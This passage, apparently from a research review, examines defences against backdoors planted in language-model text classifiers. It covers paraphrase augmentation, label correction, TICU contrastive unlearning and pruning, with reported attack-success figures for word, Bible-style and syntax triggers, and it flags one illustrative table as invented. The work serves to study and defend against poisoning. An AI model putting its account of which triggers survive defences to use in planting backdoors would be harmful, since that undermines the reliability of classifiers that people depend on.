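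Zhai, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *NCL*, ran almost this experiment on BERT with SST-2. They added three paraphrases of each text and tested two further steps. The first corrects labels by training a model on the poisoned data, using it to label the paraphrases and taking a vote. If paraphrasing has destroyed the trigger, even a backdoored model should give the correct label. The second uses a contrastive loss to train the model to represent a text and its paraphrases by similar vectors. The table gives attack success in per cent.

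| Training | Word trigger | Bible style |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 90.13 |
| Paraphrases added, labels kept | 100 | 89.14 |
| Paraphrases and label correction | 69.87 | 86.95 |
| Paraphrases and contrastive loss | 81.14 | 83.88 |
| Paraphrases and both steps | 48.25 | 70.50 |

Paraphrases alone did nothing against the word trigger and almost nothing against the style trigger. Even the full method left both backdoors working much of the time.

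The label correction gives a rough idea of which triggers paraphrasing destroys. It caught 83% of the poisoned labels for the word trigger and 77% for a fixed sentence, but only 40% for Bible style and 33% for syntax. A paraphrase can drop a meaningless word without changing what the text says, while a biblical tone or an unusual sentence structure may well survive.

The correction also flagged about 10% of clean labels in the word-trigger dataset and 23% in the syntax one. At Zhai and colleagues' poisoning rates, that means it flagged more clean labels than poisoned ones. Of 1,000 examples in the word-trigger dataset, 100 would be poisoned, and the correction would catch 83 of them but also flag 90 of the 900 clean ones. In the syntax dataset, where the poisoning rate was 20%, it would catch 66 and wrongly flag 184. Even so, clean accuracy with the full method stayed within about half a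 point of the undefended model's in both cases.

The effect also depends on the kind of rewriting. Zhai and colleagues also rewrote the test inputs without changing the model. Translating them into another language and back left the word trigger's success rate at 99.89%, perhaps because a translator copies an unknown string unchanged. Rewriting them into a common sentence structure left the word trigger's success rate at 100%, but cut the syntax trigger's from 97.04% to 44.32%. A defender who doesn't know the type of trigger can't tell which rewriting to use.

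A planted rule needs counterexamples, meaning texts that contain the trigger and have the right label. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, whose authors also ran the comparison of six pruning rules, creates them deliberately. The method, TICU, looks for suspicious clusters in the training data, estimates the trigger from them and inserts it into clean texts. With $x$ for a clean text, $x^t$ for the same text with the trigger, $f$ for the model's predicted probabilities, $h$ for its internal vector, $\theta$ for its weights and $\theta_t$ for the backdoored weights, TICU minimises

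$$L_{\mathrm{clean}}+\lambda_1\big[\mathrm{KL}(f(x)\,\|\,f(x^t))+\mathrm{KL}(f(x^t)\,\|\,f(x))\big]+\lambda_2\big[1-\cos(h(x),h(x^t))\big]+\lambda_3\lVert\theta-\theta_t\rVert^2 .$$

The KL terms measure how far the trigger moves the prediction, and the cosine term measures how far it moves the internal vector. On SST-2 with BERT, the repaired model classified 92.0% of texts with a word trigger correctly, against 91.2% for a model trained from scratch on clean data. With the syntax trigger, accuracy was 73.9% against 74.8%. TICU did much worse with Mistral 7B on news articles with the syntax trigger, where accuracy was 46.8% against 78.5%.

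The last term mattered most, which is surprising because it holds the weights close to their backdoored values. Removing it raised the LFR from 9.33% to 40.93% for a word trigger in Qwen2. According to the TICU paper, the term stabilises the unlearning. The method requires the poisoned dataset or some other way to learn the trigger, which someone who has downloaded only the finished model won't have.

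*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an attacker who controls training can also arrange poisoned examples in ways that may make the backdoor harder to remove.

### Four versions of one classifier

An experimenter needs four versions of the same classifier to find out whether pruning and augmentation each make the other more effective. The accuracies under attack in this table are invented.

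| | Original data | Augmented data |
|---|---|---|
| Not pruned | 10% | 25% |
| Pruned | 18% | 30% |

Pruning alone adds 8 points and augmentation alone adds 15. If the gains were independent, the pair would reach 33%, but it reaches only 30%. The interaction is

$$30-18-25+10=-3,$$

so the two methods partly do the same work. The pair is still the best of the four, and a user who already augments would gain 5 points by pruning as well. A paper that reported only the 10% and the 30% would leave readers free to credit all 20 points to whichever part they liked.

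An interaction is harder to measure than a single accuracy because it combines the errors of four accuracies. If each accuracy came from 1,000 separate test texts, the standard error of the interaction would be about 2.5 points, so an interaction of −3 points could easily be due to chance. Variation between training runs would add further error. The same four models should also be tested on clean text, since accuracy there may fall even if it rises under attack.

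Methods can also reinforce each other. The NCL table reports results for label correction alone, the contrastive loss alone, both and neither, all with paraphrases. Against the Bible-style attack, label correction lowered attack success by 2.2 points and the contrastive loss by 5.3, but together they lowered it by 18.6. Testing each step only on its own would have made both look nearly useless. Against the word trigger, using both lowered attack success by 51.8 points, only slightly more than the 49.0 obtained by adding their separate reductions.

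### Why the retraining must be equal

Adding three altered copies of each text makes each pass through the data four times as long. If classifiers trained on the augmented data get the same number of passes, they take four times as many steps, and any gain could come from the extra training. Pruned classifiers usually get extra training too, from a further round of fine-tuning. In a fair test, all four versions (pruning only, augmentation only, both, and neither) train for the same number of steps at the same learning rate.

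Bai, Tabia and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Beyond Pruning Criteria*, show how much retraining can matter in image networks. They removed about 75% of the computation from a network by cutting either the channels with the smallest weights or channels chosen at random. They then retrained it with a learning rate that fell either in steps or smoothly. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under a PGD attack, in per cent.

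| Channels removed | Rate falls in steps | Rate falls smoothly |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights | 61.02 / 13.30 | 59.02 / 9.57 |
| Random | 59.77 / 10.84 | 57.06 / 8.89 |

Changing the learning-rate schedule lowered both measures more than replacing a sensible pruning rule with random pruning. The retraining data mattered far more. In another network, with the amount of pruning held fixed, setting the adversarial share of the retraining data to 20% raised accuracy under PGD from 44.25% to 66.81% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.35 points. With a share of 100%, clean accuracy was only 23%.

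Bai and colleagues' main results also omit an unpruned network retrained with adversarial images. Against FGSM, a one-step attack, an unpruned ResNet-50 without this retraining was right 47.2% of the time, a pruned one 45.3%, and a pruned one with the retraining 71.5%. An unpruned network with the same retraining might have matched or beaten 71.5%, in which case pruning would have contributed nothing to robustness.

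The choice of what to prune may still matter. The five rules that Bai and colleagues compared ignore how the network behaves under attack. They also tried setting each layer's share of the cuts by its sensitivity to attack. With adversarial retraining in both versions, this raised accuracy under PGD from 10.78% to 21.06% in one case, but by less than two points in the other three. The robust tickets give stronger evidence, because their advantage over ordinary tickets came from the choice of weights. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a review, cites conflicting studies on whether a robust subnetwork owes more to its inherited weights or to fine-tuning.

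Retraining also confounds tests of pruning against backdoors. In *Expose Before You Defend* (2024), the defender first makes a backdoored BERT forget its ordinary task, which exposes the backdoor, and then removes the backdoor. Fine-tuning alone also did well on average, although it left attack success nearly 20% higher on two datasets. In PURE, the fine-tuning penalty mattered more than pruning against BadNets and RIPPLe. Augmented text might provide some of the same protection as that penalty, and a four-way test could check this.

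### The nearest published tests

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* comes close to the full design for adversarial text. It compares an unchanged classifier, one with its two most vulnerable heads switched off, one trained on perturbed embeddings (adversarial training) and one trained on a mixture of one adversarial text for every three clean ones (augmentation). On comments from the Jigsaw dataset, switching off heads worked at least as well as adversarial training and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points. Augmentation gave similar robustness but lowered clean accuracy by 6.1 points in BERT and 10.9 in RoBERTa. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written toxic text, augmentation worked far better than the other methods, and switching off heads was the weakest.

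The proposed explanation is that the Jigsaw classifiers depend on a few vulnerable heads, while the ToxiGen classifiers rely on many heads. If so, the two methods suit different models, and combining them might help a classifier that falls between these two cases, though none of the four versions combined them.

The ToxiGen gains may overstate how much augmentation helps. It improved accuracy on adversarial text by 45.3 points in BERT and 58.9 in RoBERTa, and these gains seem to equal the final accuracies. If so, the unchanged classifiers got every adversarial text wrong, presumably because the researchers had kept only texts that fooled them. Any retrained classifier would get some of those texts right simply because it differs from the original. Generating new adversarial texts against each classifier would remove this advantage.

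*RoChBert* (2022) protects Chinese-language BERT classifiers with data augmentation and extra features from what it calls an adversarial graph, but does not use pruning. Each method alone lowered two measures of attack success. Using both lowered one measure further but raised the other, so whether combining them helps depends on the measure.

DisPAT, presented at the neural-network conference IJCNN in 2022, combines pruning with altered text. A discriminator, a second model trained to tell texts apart, screens the altered texts, and the method prunes neurons according to their salience on adversarial examples. Adversarial text therefore affects both the training data and which neurons are pruned. Separating these effects would require testing one version that prunes the same neurons without the screened text and another that trains on the screened text without pruning.

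No published study appears to have run all four conditions on a backdoored text classifier. At the speeds Zhao and colleagues reported for PURE, running each condition five times would take a day or two on one graphics card, even with four times as many training steps.
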